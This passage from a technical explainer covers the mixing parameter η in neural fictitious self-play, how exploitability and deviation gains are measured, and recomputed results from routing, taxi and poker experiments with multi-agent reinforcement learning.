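σ = (1 − η) × π + η × β = π + η × (β − π)

Fictitious play moves the average from π towards β, so σ is a forecast of where the average will be if the opponent keeps playing β. Heinrich and Silver took the idea from Shamma and Arslan's 2005 work on continuous-time fictitious play, in which players respond to the others' averages plus η times those averages' rate of change. This is why Heinrich and Silver call η the anticipatory parameter.

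If the opponent's best response stays the same for s episodes after the first t, it gains a share of s/(t + s) in the average. That share equals η when s = ηt/(1 − η), so the forecast is for s episodes ahead. After 900,000 episodes, η = 0.1 gives a forecast for 100,000 episodes ahead, which is one ninth of the training so far. With η = 0.5, the forecast is for 900,000 episodes ahead, and the best response is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

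Anticipation can make the average strategies much less exploitable. In the matching pennies example from the first section, with the same made-up counts, each player can instead respond to the mixture with η = 0.1, using the other's most recent best response as β. From round 3 onwards, the players then cycle through heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails and tails–heads, spending one round on each instead of repeating each pair for longer and longer runs. After 1,000 rounds, the exploitability of the averages is at most 0.001, compared with about 0.02 in ordinary fictitious play. The players now react to each other's changes before the averages have moved far from one half.

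It works this well because the fast cycle has equal numbers of heads and tails, and so does the equilibrium. Now suppose player 1 wins 7 instead of 1 when both show heads. In the new equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 0.2, but the fast cycle still pushes their averages towards one half. The averages rise until a player's share of heads reaches 0.2/(1 − η). Above that level, the opponent's best response is the same whatever the player did last, and this stops the fast cycle. The averages settle there:

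| η | Each player's share of heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.202 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.222 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 1.00 |

In this game, the averages settle at an exploitability of η/(1 − η). Further training would not reduce it, even though both players compute perfect best responses to the mixtures they face. The effect may be smaller in NFSP, because the Q-learner trains on a memory that contains many different best responses, so the swings partly average out.

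A similar formula gives a limit for any two-player game. A perfect response to the mixture falls short of the best response to the average policy by at most

η/(1 − η) × R

where R is again the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. This is R/9 for η = 0.1. For η = 0.5 it is R, so there is no useful guarantee. With a fixed η, then, the shortfall need not tend to zero, and Leslie and Collins's theorem doesn't cover NFSP even if both networks learn perfectly. Shamma and Arslan's results don't fill the gap. According to *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, they apply only to continuous time and rely on a permanent bonus for playing randomly.

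With more players, η in the formula becomes the chance that at least one of the others is playing its best response. For η = 0.1, this chance is 19% with three players, 61% with ten, and practically 100% with 200. However, the formula gives a worst case. In the two-road example, η = 0.1 shifts only ten cars from one road to the other, which may hardly matter to any single driver.

### Letting the mixing probability decay

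If η falls towards zero, so does the extra shortfall, and the agents come closer to responding to the others' true averages. But they also produce less and less best-response data. Over a million episodes, an agent can expect to play its best response this often:

| Schedule for η at episode t | Best-response episodes | Of these, in the second half of training | Half of them are over by episode |
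|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 100,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 1/√t | 2,000 | 590 | 250,000 |
| 1/t | 14 | 0.7 | 750 |

The last schedule gives the average-policy learner too little data. A player makes at most four decisions in a hand of Leduc poker, so 14 hands would produce at most 56 pairs, less than half of the 128 in one of Heinrich and Silver's training batches. Half of these hands would also come from the first 750 episodes, when the Q-network has learned very little.

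The 1/√t schedule has a milder version of the same problem. The reservoir gives all best-response episodes equal weight, so the first quarter of training would supply half of the average policy. Weighting each stored pair by 1/η, using the value of η when the agent stored it, would correct this. A pair stored when η was 0.01 would then count ten times as much as one stored when η was 0.1. This restores equal weight for all periods of training, but the average becomes noisier because its later part depends on few examples.

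Without the correction, keeping η at 0.1 for most of training and reducing it only near the end comes too late to make much difference. Suppose an agent uses 0.1 for the first 900,000 episodes and 0.01 for the last 100,000. It plays about 90,000 best-response episodes in the first period and 1,000 in the second, so the improved responses from the second period make up only about 1% of the average policy.

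#### The schedule of 2015

Heinrich and colleagues used a decaying η in the first version of fictitious self-play, and they generated the average-policy learner's data separately so that it would not run short. In every iteration, the program first played some episodes in which all players followed their mixtures. It then played extra episodes for each player, in which that player followed its best response throughout and the others followed their mixtures. In Leduc poker, once the memories were full, they used two episodes with all players following their mixtures and one best-response episode per player. Each player therefore got a new best-response episode in every iteration, however small η had become.

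When η = 1/k at iteration k, mixing the old average with the newest best response gives exactly the new average of fictitious play. The mixing probability then equals the averaging weight, which may have caused some of the later confusion.

They had to adjust this rule because the best-response learner's memory was finite. It held 40,000 episodes, and each iteration replaced only three of them. Even if the newest best response had its proper share of the new episodes, it would have far too small a share of the whole memory. They therefore set

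η = α/(γ × p)

where p is the fraction of the memory replaced in each iteration, here 3/40,000, and γ is the number of iterations that count as one round of fictitious play, which they set to 10. When α is 0.0001, η is about 0.13, over a thousand times as large. It still falls in proportion to α.

#### Decay with many agents

Other published schedules that decay η are hard to find. Experiments usually keep η constant and reduce the exploration rate instead, as Kumar and Varakantham did with teams of five to ten agents. There seems to be no published test of a decaying η with many agents.

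The 2015 method would be inefficient with 200 agents. Giving each agent a separate best-response episode takes 200 episodes and produces 200 records of best-response play. If all agents instead use η = 0.1, about 20 of them play their best responses in each episode, so the same 200 episodes produce about 4,000 records.

A possible compromise is to let η decay to a minimum value. For example, η could be 1/√t until it reaches 0.02, at episode 2,500, and then stay there. Each agent would play about 20,000 best-response episodes in a million, and in the two-road example the swings would be a fifth as large as with η = 0.1. Some of the extra shortfall would remain because of the minimum, so this still wouldn't meet the conditions of the theorem. This schedule is reasonable to try, but the evidence so far doesn't show whether it would beat a constant η.

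### Anticipatory fictitious play

It is also possible to anticipate the opponent without a fixed η. Cloud, Wang and Kerr developed a method for this in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, whose published version appeared in 2023. Each round has three steps:

1. Each player works out a provisional best response to the other's average, as in ordinary fictitious play.
2. Each player adds the other's provisional response to the other's average, with the usual weight of about 1/k, and works out a best response to the result.
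3. Each player adds only this second response to its own average and discards the provisional one.

The forecast covers only one round ahead, so its effect on the target shrinks as training goes on. The average still gains a new best response in every round, but each round requires two best responses per player instead of one.

In two-player zero-sum games, the paper proves that the method converges and that Robinson's bound on the error also applies to it. For rock-paper-scissors and a similar game with four actions, it proves that the error shrinks as 1/t however the players break ties. With ordinary fictitious play and random tie-breaking, the error in these games shrinks no faster than 1/√t. The method is faster because it shortens the long runs of repeated actions that slow down ordinary fictitious play.

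The paper also compared the methods on 1,000 random zero-sum games with 30 actions per player, giving both the same number of best responses. The anticipatory version was ahead in half the games after about six best responses and in practically all of them after 130.

The results with reinforcement learning were mixed. The experiments trained 11 policies in sequence and repeated this ten times per method. In ordinary fictitious play, each new policy trains against all its predecessors equally. In the anticipatory version, it trains against every second predecessor plus the latest one. In TinyFighter, a simple fighting game with a maximum reward of 20, the estimated worst-case loss was 7.4 with anticipation and 10.6 without. In Running With Scissors, where players collect items before playing a form of rock-paper-scissors, the two methods did about equally well.

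Eleven policies may be too few to show the difference, since ordinary fictitious play was also ahead early on in many of the random games. The tests also estimate worst-case loss by using each new policy as the opponent that tries to beat its predecessors, so the estimate is too low if that policy is weak. All these tests used two-player zero-sum games, so they don't show whether anticipation helps in general-sum games. In the two-road example, anticipation would help only if the drivers didn't all anticipate the same change and switch roads together.

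### What the tuning experiments found

The usual value of η, 0.1, comes from Heinrich and Silver, who tuned NFSP by hand. In Leduc poker, they also tried η = 0.5 with the other settings unchanged, and exploitability plateaued at a higher level. They think 0.5 most likely breaks the stability conditions of continuous-time fictitious play, which depend on the game, but they didn't test this. The game with the uneven payoffs shows how this can happen.

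Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tuned NFSP as a baseline for their own method. They looked for the best settings for three different goals, in Leduc poker with two and with three players. These are the values of η they chose:

| Goal | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total deviation gain | 0.1 | 0.5 |
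| Highest winnings against random players | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Highest winnings against a strong fixed strategy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The strong strategy came from 500 iterations of counterfactual regret minimisation. The first row for two players matches Heinrich and Silver's result. The other rows show that the best value for reaching equilibrium may not be the best for winning against particular opponents. An agent that wins more from weak players may also be easier for a strong player to exploit.

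The result for three players is more surprising, since the limit on the shortfall gets worse as players are added. The worst case may be a poor guide in practice. But the evidence is weak, because Lanctot and colleagues list only 0.1 and 0.5 as candidates for η. They also tuned the learning rates and the size of the reservoir, and the chosen settings differ in several respects, so η may not be the reason for the better results. For the two-player equilibrium test, the listed candidates for η are all 0.001 or smaller, even though the chosen value is 0.1. This looks like a copying error.

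Lanctot and colleagues also let agents attempt illegal moves in their version of Leduc. An agent that did so lost 14, and no other player gained that amount. This made the training game general-sum, although they measured the deviation gains in the original game.

Later work has mostly kept η at 0.1. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reproduced results from a widely used collection of games and algorithms, searched over the exploration rate, both learning rates and the interval between target-network updates, but did not vary η. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* took its NFSP settings from that study. The popularity of 0.1 is therefore weaker evidence for it than it seems, because many of those who use it never compared it with other values.

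Broad searches don't settle the question either. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) tried 50 configurations of NFSP in each of five games, with three runs of 10 million steps per configuration. It scaled the default settings by random powers of two, all at the same time, which is a sensible way to find a good combination but can't isolate the effect of η. According to the paper, better settings may also lie too far from the defaults for such a search to find them.

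Other kinds of game may need quite different values. In *Value Variance Minimization for Learning Approximate Equilibrium in Aggregation Systems* (2020), NFSP did best with η = 0.1 in a taxi simulator and η = 0.8 in two routing games.

For a new game, it is worth trying several values of η, such as 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, on a small version of the game with everything else fixed, and repeating each run with different random seeds. If exploitability levels off at a lower value when η is smaller, the agents are probably responding too strongly to each other's latest policies. If a small η gives worse results, it helps to check how many best-response episodes each agent has played, because the average-policy network may have too little data. In that case, a longer run would help more than a larger η.

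## Measuring the result, with a routing game of 200 agents

A change to the training, such as a new value of η, helps only if the finished policies improve. When the aim is an equilibrium, the quantity to measure is each player's deviation gain. A program can calculate this gain exactly in a game as small as Leduc poker but has to estimate it in most larger games.

### Estimating a deviation gain

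The test for one player has five steps:

1. Stop all learning and freeze every player's policy. Turn off exploration and the mixing of two policies, so that each agent plays only the policy under test.
2. Play many games and record the player's average payoff.
3. Replace the player with a new learner and train it against the frozen policies of the others.
4. Freeze the new policy as well, play many new games and record its average payoff.
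5. Subtract the first average from the second.

Work on two-player zero-sum games often skips step 2. The players' current payoffs cancel out, so the sum of the two best-response payoffs equals the sum of the deviation gains. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) uses this shortcut, but it fails in general-sum games. When the two drivers each toss a coin to choose between two roads, a best response to a coin-tosser earns 0.5, so the shortcut gives a total gain of 1. But both drivers already earn 0.5, so neither can gain anything by deviating.

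Chance also affects the estimate. If a player's payoff has a standard deviation of 1 from game to game, playing 10,000 games in step 2 and another 10,000 in step 4 gives a standard error of about 0.014, so a gain of 0.01 is indistinguishable from zero. Using the same shuffles in both steps usually reduces the noise. A tester who saves several versions of the new policy and keeps the best one should measure it again on fresh games, because its high score may have been luck.

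With 200 agents, a full test takes 200 training runs, unless many agents share a policy and a role. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the mean gain but can easily miss the largest. If just one of the 200 agents has a large gain, a sample of 20 has a 10% chance of including it.

### Why the estimate is a lower bound

The player could have used any strategy the new learner finds, so the true deviation gain is at least as large as the gain measured for the learner, apart from noise.

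Timbers and colleagues checked how much a learned response misses, using policies whose exact exploitability they could calculate. Their tester combines a neural network with tree search, and it knows the frozen opponent's policy, which lets it work out how likely each hidden hand is. These are the results for the versions with a neural network:

| Game | Frozen policy | Share of the exact value found |
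|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained by reinforcement learning | 93% |
| Liar's Dice | Random | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | Trained by reinforcement learning | 97% |
| Simplified no-limit hold'em | Always folds | 100% |
| Simplified no-limit hold'em | Random | 99% |
| Simplified no-limit hold'em | Always calls | 69% |

An older test, designed by hand for poker, reached 99% of the exact value against the player who always calls, but only 65% against the random player. It assumes that the opponent will call, which is true of the first player. Every test gives a lower bound, so it makes sense to use several and keep the largest gain.

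In chess, the tester learned to beat an AlphaZero-style agent trained for 50,000 batches, but failed completely against agents trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a game against the stronger agents and so had no reward to learn from. In Go, it learned to beat an agent that had won every game against two established programs, by exploiting a weakness in how the agent handled the end of the game. The tester needed much more training when the agent had more time to search, so the amount of training needed to find a weakness also indicates how hard the agent is to exploit.

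Learning a best response is slow. In Leduc poker it took 150 seconds, while an exact calculation took 30 microseconds. An exact calculation is better wherever it is feasible.

### Why payoffs and match results mislead

Playing two sets of trained agents against each other is a poor way to measure how exploitable the losers are, because even a strong player may win much less than a best response would. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy only ties with a player who always chooses rock, even though paper would beat that player every time. Timbers and colleagues found a similar result in Leduc poker, where a nearly perfect policy won 0.72 per game against an agent trained by reinforcement learning, about 30% of what a best response would have won. Rankings can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information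 Games* suggests that this may have made it harder to tune methods by match results.

In general-sum games, winning a match may not be desirable. In Chicken, a driver who always stays on course never scores less than the other driver, and beats a driver who swerves by 7 to 2. But if both drivers stay on course, they crash and score 0, and either could have scored 2 by swerving.

Average payoffs don't measure distance from equilibrium either, as the first section showed for two drivers who both leave. They can also depend on who the partners are. Lanctot and colleagues found that agents trained by independent reinforcement learning can overfit to the agents they trained with, so they do well together but badly with any others. Swapping in agents from a separate training run can reveal this overfitting, which payoffs recorded during training won't show.

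### Which policy to test

The convergence theorems for fictitious play apply to the average policies, so those are the natural ones to test. An agent's current best response can be far from equilibrium even when training has gone well. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it always plays the same action, so an opponent who knows which action wins every game.

The best responses are still useful for a first check that requires no new training. If an agent's current best response, with exploration switched off, earns more than its average policy against the others' average policies, the difference is a lower bound on the agent's deviation gain. If it earns no more, the full test is still necessary.

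Some people use a greedy version of the average policy, which always takes the most likely action. This did better in Heinrich and Silver's hold'em matches, but it is a different policy. Suppose 200 drivers choose between two identical roads, and each driver's average policy picks road A with probability 0.51. The average policies put about 102 cars on road A. The greedy versions put all 200 there, and any one driver would gain by switching to the empty road. If 102 drivers always took road A and 98 always took road B, making their policies greedy would change nothing. So the test has to use the same policies that the agents will use later.

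### A network with two populations

*Value Variance Minimization for Learning Approximate Equilibrium in Aggregation Systems* (Tanvi Verma and Pradeep Varakantham, 2020) compares NFSP with other methods in a general-sum game with many agents. The result is older, but the game is small enough to check by hand.

Two populations of 100 agents send packets through the same network. Population 1 sends from A to B and can choose the paths AB, ACDB (through C and then D) or ADB. Population 2 sends from E to F and can choose EF, ECDF or ECF. Each edge has a cost that depends on its load φ, the amount of traffic on it:

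| Edge | Cost | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| AB | φ + 2 | Population 1 |
| AC | φ/2 | Population 1 |
| AD | φ | Population 1 |
| DB | φ/3 | Population 1 |
| CD | 3φ | Both |
| EC | 0.5 | Population 2 |
| CF | φ | Population 2 |
| DF | φ/4 | Population 2 |
| EF | φ + 1 | Population 2 |

Each agent tries to minimize the sum of the costs on its path. The two populations compete only for the edge from C to D.

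The text gives each population a total mass of 0.5, but the published costs fit only a mass of 1. With a mass of 0.5, the path ECF could never cost more than 1 and EF could never cost less than 1, so the equilibrium wouldn't put 22% of population 2 on EF. The calculations below therefore use a mass of 1 for each population, so a load of 0.25 means 25 agents.

The game comes from *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Krichene, Drighès and Bayen, 2014), which treats each agent as infinitely small. At equilibrium, every path a population uses has the same cost, and none of its unused paths has a lower cost. Like the earlier traffic example, this is a potential game. With infinitely small agents, the potential is the area under each edge's cost curve from zero to its current load, summed over all edges. The loads that minimise the potential are an equilibrium.

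Verma and Varakantham found the equilibrium this way. In population 1, nobody takes AB, 18.7% take ACDB and 81.3% take ADB, at a cost of about 1.14. In population 2, 22.3% take EF, 5.3% take ECDF and 72.4% take ECF, at a cost of about 1.22. Setting the path costs equal and solving the equations gives nearly the same shares.

They then trained agents, each with its own neural network, by four methods. The first two were independent Q-learning and NFSP. The third was mean-field Q-learning, where each agent learns the value of its actions given the average action of its neighbours. The fourth was their own method, in which a central agent suggests actions to everyone during training. It chooses suggestions that should make agents in the same position expect similar payoffs. The agents sometimes follow these suggestions and otherwise try to play their best responses.

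NFSP had two unusual settings here. The mixing probability was 0.8, not the 0.1 used for taxis, and the agents received everybody's joint action, which standard NFSP doesn't provide. The authors shared the joint action to make the comparison fairer, because the central agent gives their own method extra information during training. In earlier work they had found that NFSP did worse without the joint action.

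The paper reports the most that any agent could save by changing its path alone:

| Method | Largest deviation gain |
|---|---|
| Independent learners | 0.971 |
| NFSP | 0.792 |
| Mean-field Q-learning | 0.15 |
| The authors' method | 0.07 |

On this measure, NFSP is only a little better than independent learning and far worse than the other two.

### What the largest gain hides

The paper also includes a table of the share of agents on each path, so the costs can be recomputed. Of the figures below, only the shares and the two largest gains appear in the paper. The rest are calculated from that table.

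With NFSP, 11.6% of population 1 and 16.4% of population 2 use the edge from C to D, so its load is 0.116 + 0.164 = 0.280. The load from D to B is 0.116 + 0.880 = 0.996. The path costs are:

- AB: 0.004 + 2 = 2.004
- ACDB: 0.116/2 + 3 × 0.280 + 0.996/3 = 1.230
- ADB: 0.880 + 0.996/3 = 1.212
- EF: 0.010 + 1 = 1.010
- ECDF: 0.5 + 3 × 0.280 + 0.164/4 = 1.381
- ECF: 0.5 + 0.826 = 1.326

An agent's gain is the cost of its path minus the cost of the cheapest path open to it. The same steps give the figures for independent learners:

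| Path | NFSP: share | NFSP: cost | NFSP: gain | Independent: share | Independent: cost | Independent: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.004 | 2.004 | 0.792 | 0.055 | 2.055 | 0.971 |
| ACDB | 0.116 | 1.230 | 0.018 | 0.176 | 1.195 | 0.111 |
| ADB | 0.880 | 1.212 | 0 | 0.769 | 1.084 | 0 |
| EF | 0.010 | 1.010 | 0 | 0.217 | 1.217 | 0.022 |
| ECDF | 0.164 | 1.381 | 0.371 | 0.088 | 1.314 | 0.119 |
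| ECF | 0.826 | 1.326 | 0.316 | 0.695 | 1.195 | 0 |

The published 0.792 comes entirely from the 0.4% of population 1 on path AB. The other 99.6% could gain almost nothing, while most of population 2 could save about 0.32 by switching to EF.

To get the mean gain, multiply each gain by the share of agents who have it. For NFSP, this gives

- population 1: 0.004 × 0.792 + 0.116 × 0.018 = 0.005
- population 2: 0.164 × 0.371 + 0.826 × 0.316 = 0.322

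The populations are equally large, so the mean gain is about 0.16. For independent learners, it gives

- population 1: 0.055 × 0.971 + 0.176 × 0.111 = 0.073
- population 2: 0.217 × 0.022 + 0.088 × 0.119 = 0.015

with a mean of about 0.04. The ranking is reversed: NFSP has the smaller largest gain, but its mean gain is nearly four times as large. The mean gain is the exploitability defined in the first section, and the largest gain is the smallest ε for which the policies are an ε-Nash equilibrium.

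The two measures detect different mistakes. Path AB always costs at least 2, while ADB never costs more than 1.34, even if every agent takes it, so an agent can rule out AB without predicting what the others will do. Both of the largest gains therefore come from a few agents who hadn't learned to avoid AB. The crowding on ECF is a strategic error, because ECF would be a good choice if fewer agents took it.

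The largest deviation gain also depends on how the agents produce these shares. With 100 agents, 0.4% is less than half an agent, so the shares must be averages over time or over random choices. If every agent randomised with its population's shares, no agent would have a deviation gain of 0.792. The largest gain would be 0.32 for NFSP and 0.07 for independent learners, so independent learners would be ahead on this measure as well. The mean gain is the same whether or not the agents randomise this way.

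The calculation so far ignores an agent's effect on the path it joins. That effect isn't negligible with 100 agents, because one more agent on the edge from C to D raises its cost by 0.03. With the authors' method, switching from ADB to ACDB seems to save 0.07, but the agent's own traffic takes away half of this. Applying the correction to every method gives the third column below:

| Method | Mean gain | Mean gain after counting the agent's own traffic | Average cost |
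|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.18 |
| NFSP | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.27 |
| Mean-field Q-learning | 0.12 | 0.09 | 1.19 |
| The authors' method | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.19 |

Independent learners do best on the simple mean, the paper's method does best after the correction, and NFSP comes last on both. The independent learners' average cost is practically the same as at equilibrium, 1.18 in both cases, although some of them could still lower their own cost by nearly 1.

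Still, independent learning isn't clearly better than NFSP here. NFSP's potential is slightly closer to the minimum, at 0.040 above it compared with 0.052 for independent learners. The gain from switching to EF shrinks quickly as agents move there and would disappear once about a fifth of population 2 had moved, while the gain from leaving AB hardly shrinks. It is best to report the largest gain, the mean gain and the share of agents whose gain exceeds some meaningful amount, since any one of these alone can be misleading.

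### Why NFSP missed the equilibrium

Fictitious play converges in potential games, so this game should have suited NFSP. The settings and the pattern of errors suggest some possible reasons for the failure, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

The mixing probability may explain why only 1% of population 2 ended up on EF, compared with 22% at equilibrium. With η = 0.8, about 160 of the 200 agents play their latest best responses in any episode, so each agent learns to respond to the others' best responses much more than to their average policies. If the best response for population 2 were EF, about 80 agents would take it at once and its cost would rise to about 1.8. Agents could then learn that EF has a high cost, even though its cost is only 1.01 when almost nobody uses it. But 0.8 was chosen after other values were tried, so a smaller η may have caused different problems, such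 as too little data for the average-policy network.

Leftover random behaviour from early training is a less likely explanation. An untrained agent takes each path about a third of the time, so an average strategy that was slow to move away from this behaviour would have left too many agents on EF instead of too few.

It is also unclear which policy the table describes. Training stopped when the exploration rate had fallen to 0.05, so at least 5% of the actions in best-response episodes were random, or about 1.7% for each path. An average policy that included these actions should therefore give every path at least 1.7%, but the published shares for AB and EF are 0.4% and 1%. Either the agents left exploratory actions out of the record, or the network fitted rare actions poorly, or the test used something other than the average policy.

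If the joint action was an input to the average-policy network, that network learned how an agent reacts to what others do, rather than the plain average behaviour that the theorem describes.

Averaging may also matter less in this kind of game than in matching pennies. Krichene and colleagues studied learners with vanishing regret in routing games and proved that their average behaviour approaches equilibrium. Their round-by-round behaviour need not, but it does under some learning rules, including Hedge, which lowers each path's probability according to its latest delay, in steps that shrink over time. This result doesn't cover the independent learners, which use Q-learning rather than Hedge, but it shows that agents can reach equilibrium in a routing game without keeping an average.

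### Traffic with several decisions

The 2020 paper also includes a version with several stages. The network is the same, but the agents are now travellers who choose their next edge at every junction. The paper doesn't report deviation gains for this version. It compares the spread of expected costs within each population, which was smallest with the paper's own method.

They also point out that population 2's expected cost under their method was 1.22, the equilibrium value from the one-stage game. They assume this value still applies, but it probably doesn't, because travellers on ADB now reach the last edge before those on ACDB, so the two groups no longer slow each other down there. This makes ACDB more attractive, which puts more traffic on the edge from C to D. If each edge's cost depends on the travellers using it at the same time, the equilibrium cost for population 2 is 1.25, and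 nobody in that population takes ECDF. The difference is small, but a match with 1.22 is weak evidence that the method reached equilibrium.

### Taxis and equal earnings

In the taxi experiments, each agent is a driver who chooses which zone to go to next when the taxi is empty. The simulator assigns customers according to the demand and the number of taxis in each zone, and requests expire if no taxi takes them in time. Too many taxis in one zone means less work for each and lost customers elsewhere. Verma and Varakantham (2019) built an earlier version of the simulator in *Correlated Learning for Aggregation Systems*, using the GPS records of a large fleet in Singapore, with 111 zones and demand scaled down to 100 taxis.

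In the 2020 simulation based on real data, drivers using the paper's method earned about 5 to 10% more than those using NFSP or mean-field Q-learning. The advantage was also 5 to 10% in two of the three artificial cities, and 8 to 10% in the third, which had the fewest customers per taxi. Earnings varied least between drivers using the paper's method, and the paper concludes from this that its method came closer to equilibrium.

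Higher earnings alone don't support that conclusion. The 2019 taxi simulations included a cooperative benchmark, in which all drivers follow a policy that maximises the fleet's total revenue. It serves as an upper bound on total earnings. This policy may not be an equilibrium, because a single driver might earn more by ignoring it.

Equal payoffs don't prove that agents are at equilibrium. If agents are infinitely small and have the same options in the same place, they must all expect the same payoff at equilibrium, because otherwise an agent with a lower payoff could copy one with a higher payoff. But payoffs can also be equal far from equilibrium. If all of population 2 in the routing game took EF, every agent would have a cost of exactly 2, and any of them could cut it to about 0.5 by switching to ECF.

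*Value Variance Minimization for Learning Approximate Equilibrium in Aggregation Systems* acknowledges that equal payoffs are not enough for equilibrium and that agents must also be playing best responses. It assumes that they are, because each one has a best-response learner, but a test should establish whether those learners succeed. The comparison also favours the paper's own method, whose central agent is trained to reduce the variation between agents' expected payoffs. With few agents, equilibrium doesn't even require equal payoffs. In Chicken, one driver gets 7 and the other 2 at two of the three equilibria.

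A direct test would freeze all the taxi drivers but one, retrain that driver from scratch and compare its earnings before and after. Repeating this for drivers who start in different zones would estimate the mean gain. Each run trains one learner instead of 100, so the test needs much less computation than the original training.

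## Comparison with pure reinforcement learning in two-player games

NFSP showed no clear advantage over independent Q-learning in the routing game. The original poker experiments had favoured it much more strongly, and many researchers concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in games with hidden information. A much larger study from 2025 casts doubt on that conclusion. Nearly all of these experiments use zero-sum games, so despite their number, they provide limited evidence about general-sum games.

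### Deep Q-learning in Leduc poker

Heinrich and Silver reported that NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06 in Leduc poker, a level that exact fictitious play typically reaches after about 1,000 rounds. They compared it with deep Q-learning alone. A deep Q-learner's latest policy is deterministic apart from exploration, which makes it exploitable in poker, so they also tested the Q-learners' average policy over the whole of training. They obtained this average by running the NFSP code with η = 1, so that the agents always played their best responses while the average-policy network learned their average behaviour without influencing it.

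The Q-learners' latest policies were highly exploitable, as expected, but their average behaviour didn't approach an equilibrium either. Averaging afterwards isn't enough, because fictitious play averages responses to *average* behaviour, whereas these agents responded to each other's latest policies. For example, in the uneven version of matching pennies, where player 1 wins 7 if both show heads, players who always respond to the other's last move pass through all four pairs of actions in turn. Each therefore shows heads half the time, instead of a fifth of the time as at equilibrium, and their average strategies have an exploitability of 1.5 however long they play.

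Heinrich and Silver give a different explanation. Deep Q-learners generate all their experience with their current best responses, so successive games are very similar and cover few states. NFSP agents mostly play average policies that change slowly, which gives the networks steadier and more varied data. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish it from the other one.

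The tuning was reasonable for its time. Heinrich and Silver calibrated NFSP by hand and tried 12 settings for deep Q-learning, combining three learning rates, two initial exploration rates and two kinds of memory (a sliding window and a reservoir). But all 12 used a memory of two million transitions, ten times as large as the one NFSP's Q-learner had, so stale data may have hurt their performance. The best of the 12 used the sliding window, which discards old games.

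### Limit Texas hold'em

Heinrich and Silver also trained NFSP on two-player limit hold'em, after trying nine configurations. They tested the version of the average policy that always takes the most likely action against the top three programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition:

| Opponent | NFSP's result, in thousandths of a big blind per hand |
|---|---|
| escabeche | −52.1 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 |
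| Hyperborean | −13.6 |

Each margin of error is about 9. NFSP lost to all three, but not by much. A player who always folds loses 750 per hand, and expert humans win about 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games. The better half of the programs in the competition won up to 50 from each other. Those programs relied on handmade rules for grouping similar cards, while NFSP started from the raw cards and bets.

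This part of the study had no pure reinforcement learning baseline. The closest substitute is NFSP's own best-response policy, which is deterministic. For most of training, it scored between −50 and 0 against SmooCT, no worse than the average policy's score of about −50. It may still be much easier to exploit, but a match against a fixed opponent doesn't test that.

### Agents that depend on their training partners

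Lanctot and colleagues measured how much independent learners overfit to the agents they trained with. Their measure is called joint-policy correlation. They repeat the same training several times with different random seeds, and then let player 1 from each run play with player 2 from every run. Let S be the average total reward of two agents from the same run, and D the average for agents from different runs. The proportional loss is

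(S − D)/S

If S is 30 and D is 20, the agents lose a third of their reward when paired with a partner trained separately in the same way.

The tests used three grid games in which agents see only the area around them. In laser tag, an agent earns a point for hitting its opponent twice with a beam, which sends the opponent back to a starting point. In gathering, agents collect apples. In pathfind, both agents earn a point when both reach their destinations. None of these games is zero-sum. The agents were either independent learners or members of a "deep cognitive hierarchy", in which each of ten levels learns to respond to a mixture of policies from lower levels.

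| Game | Independent: same run | Independent: different runs | Loss | Hierarchy: same run | Hierarchy: different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, map 1 | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 28.2 | 26.6 | 6% |
| Laser tag, map 2 | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% | 27.0 | 23.5 | 13% |
| Laser tag, map 3 | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0% | 139.7 | 138.7 | 1% |
| Pathfind | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% | 90.2 | 91.5 | −1% |

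The losses here are calculated from the published averages. For the second map, the paper reports losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, which don't match those averages.

In laser tag, independent learners lost much of their reward when paired with unfamiliar partners, and they lost more on maps where they could see less. Training against a mixture of policies removed most of this loss. But in the other two games, where agents hardly need to coordinate, the independent learners showed little overfitting and earned more than the hierarchy, even with partners from other runs.

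These results support training against a mixture of opponents, as fictitious play does, but the test didn't include NFSP. Joint-policy correlation also doesn't measure how much an agent could gain by deviating. An agent could do equally well with partners from every run and still have a much better policy available.

Lanctot and colleagues compared NFSP with the hierarchy and a related method in Leduc poker. The other two methods improved faster at first and won more against fixed opponents, but NFSP ended up less exploitable in the two-player game. The researchers suggest that NFSP's average-policy network represents mixed behaviour late in a hand more accurately than a mixture of whole policies does.

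### Policy gradients

Deep Q-learning was an easy baseline to beat because its policy is deterministic. Policy-gradient methods, such as the PPO used to train the boxing robots, can learn stochastic policies. Their network gives a probability for each action, and training raises the probabilities of actions that turned out better than expected.

*Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues, 2018) compared several policy-gradient methods with NFSP in small poker games. In two-player Leduc, NFSP approached equilibrium faster at first, but all the new methods except one, which stopped improving, later reached a similar level. The new methods were evaluated on their latest policies, and NFSP on its average policy. Two of the new methods eventually won more than NFSP against fixed opponents based on counterfactual regret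 minimisation.

The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, since Srinivasan and colleagues tuned them but took NFSP's settings from Lanctot and colleagues. A2C, an older policy-gradient method, converged much more slowly than they did. The new methods had no convergence guarantee. In matching pennies, their action probabilities circle the equilibrium, and only the averages over time approach it.

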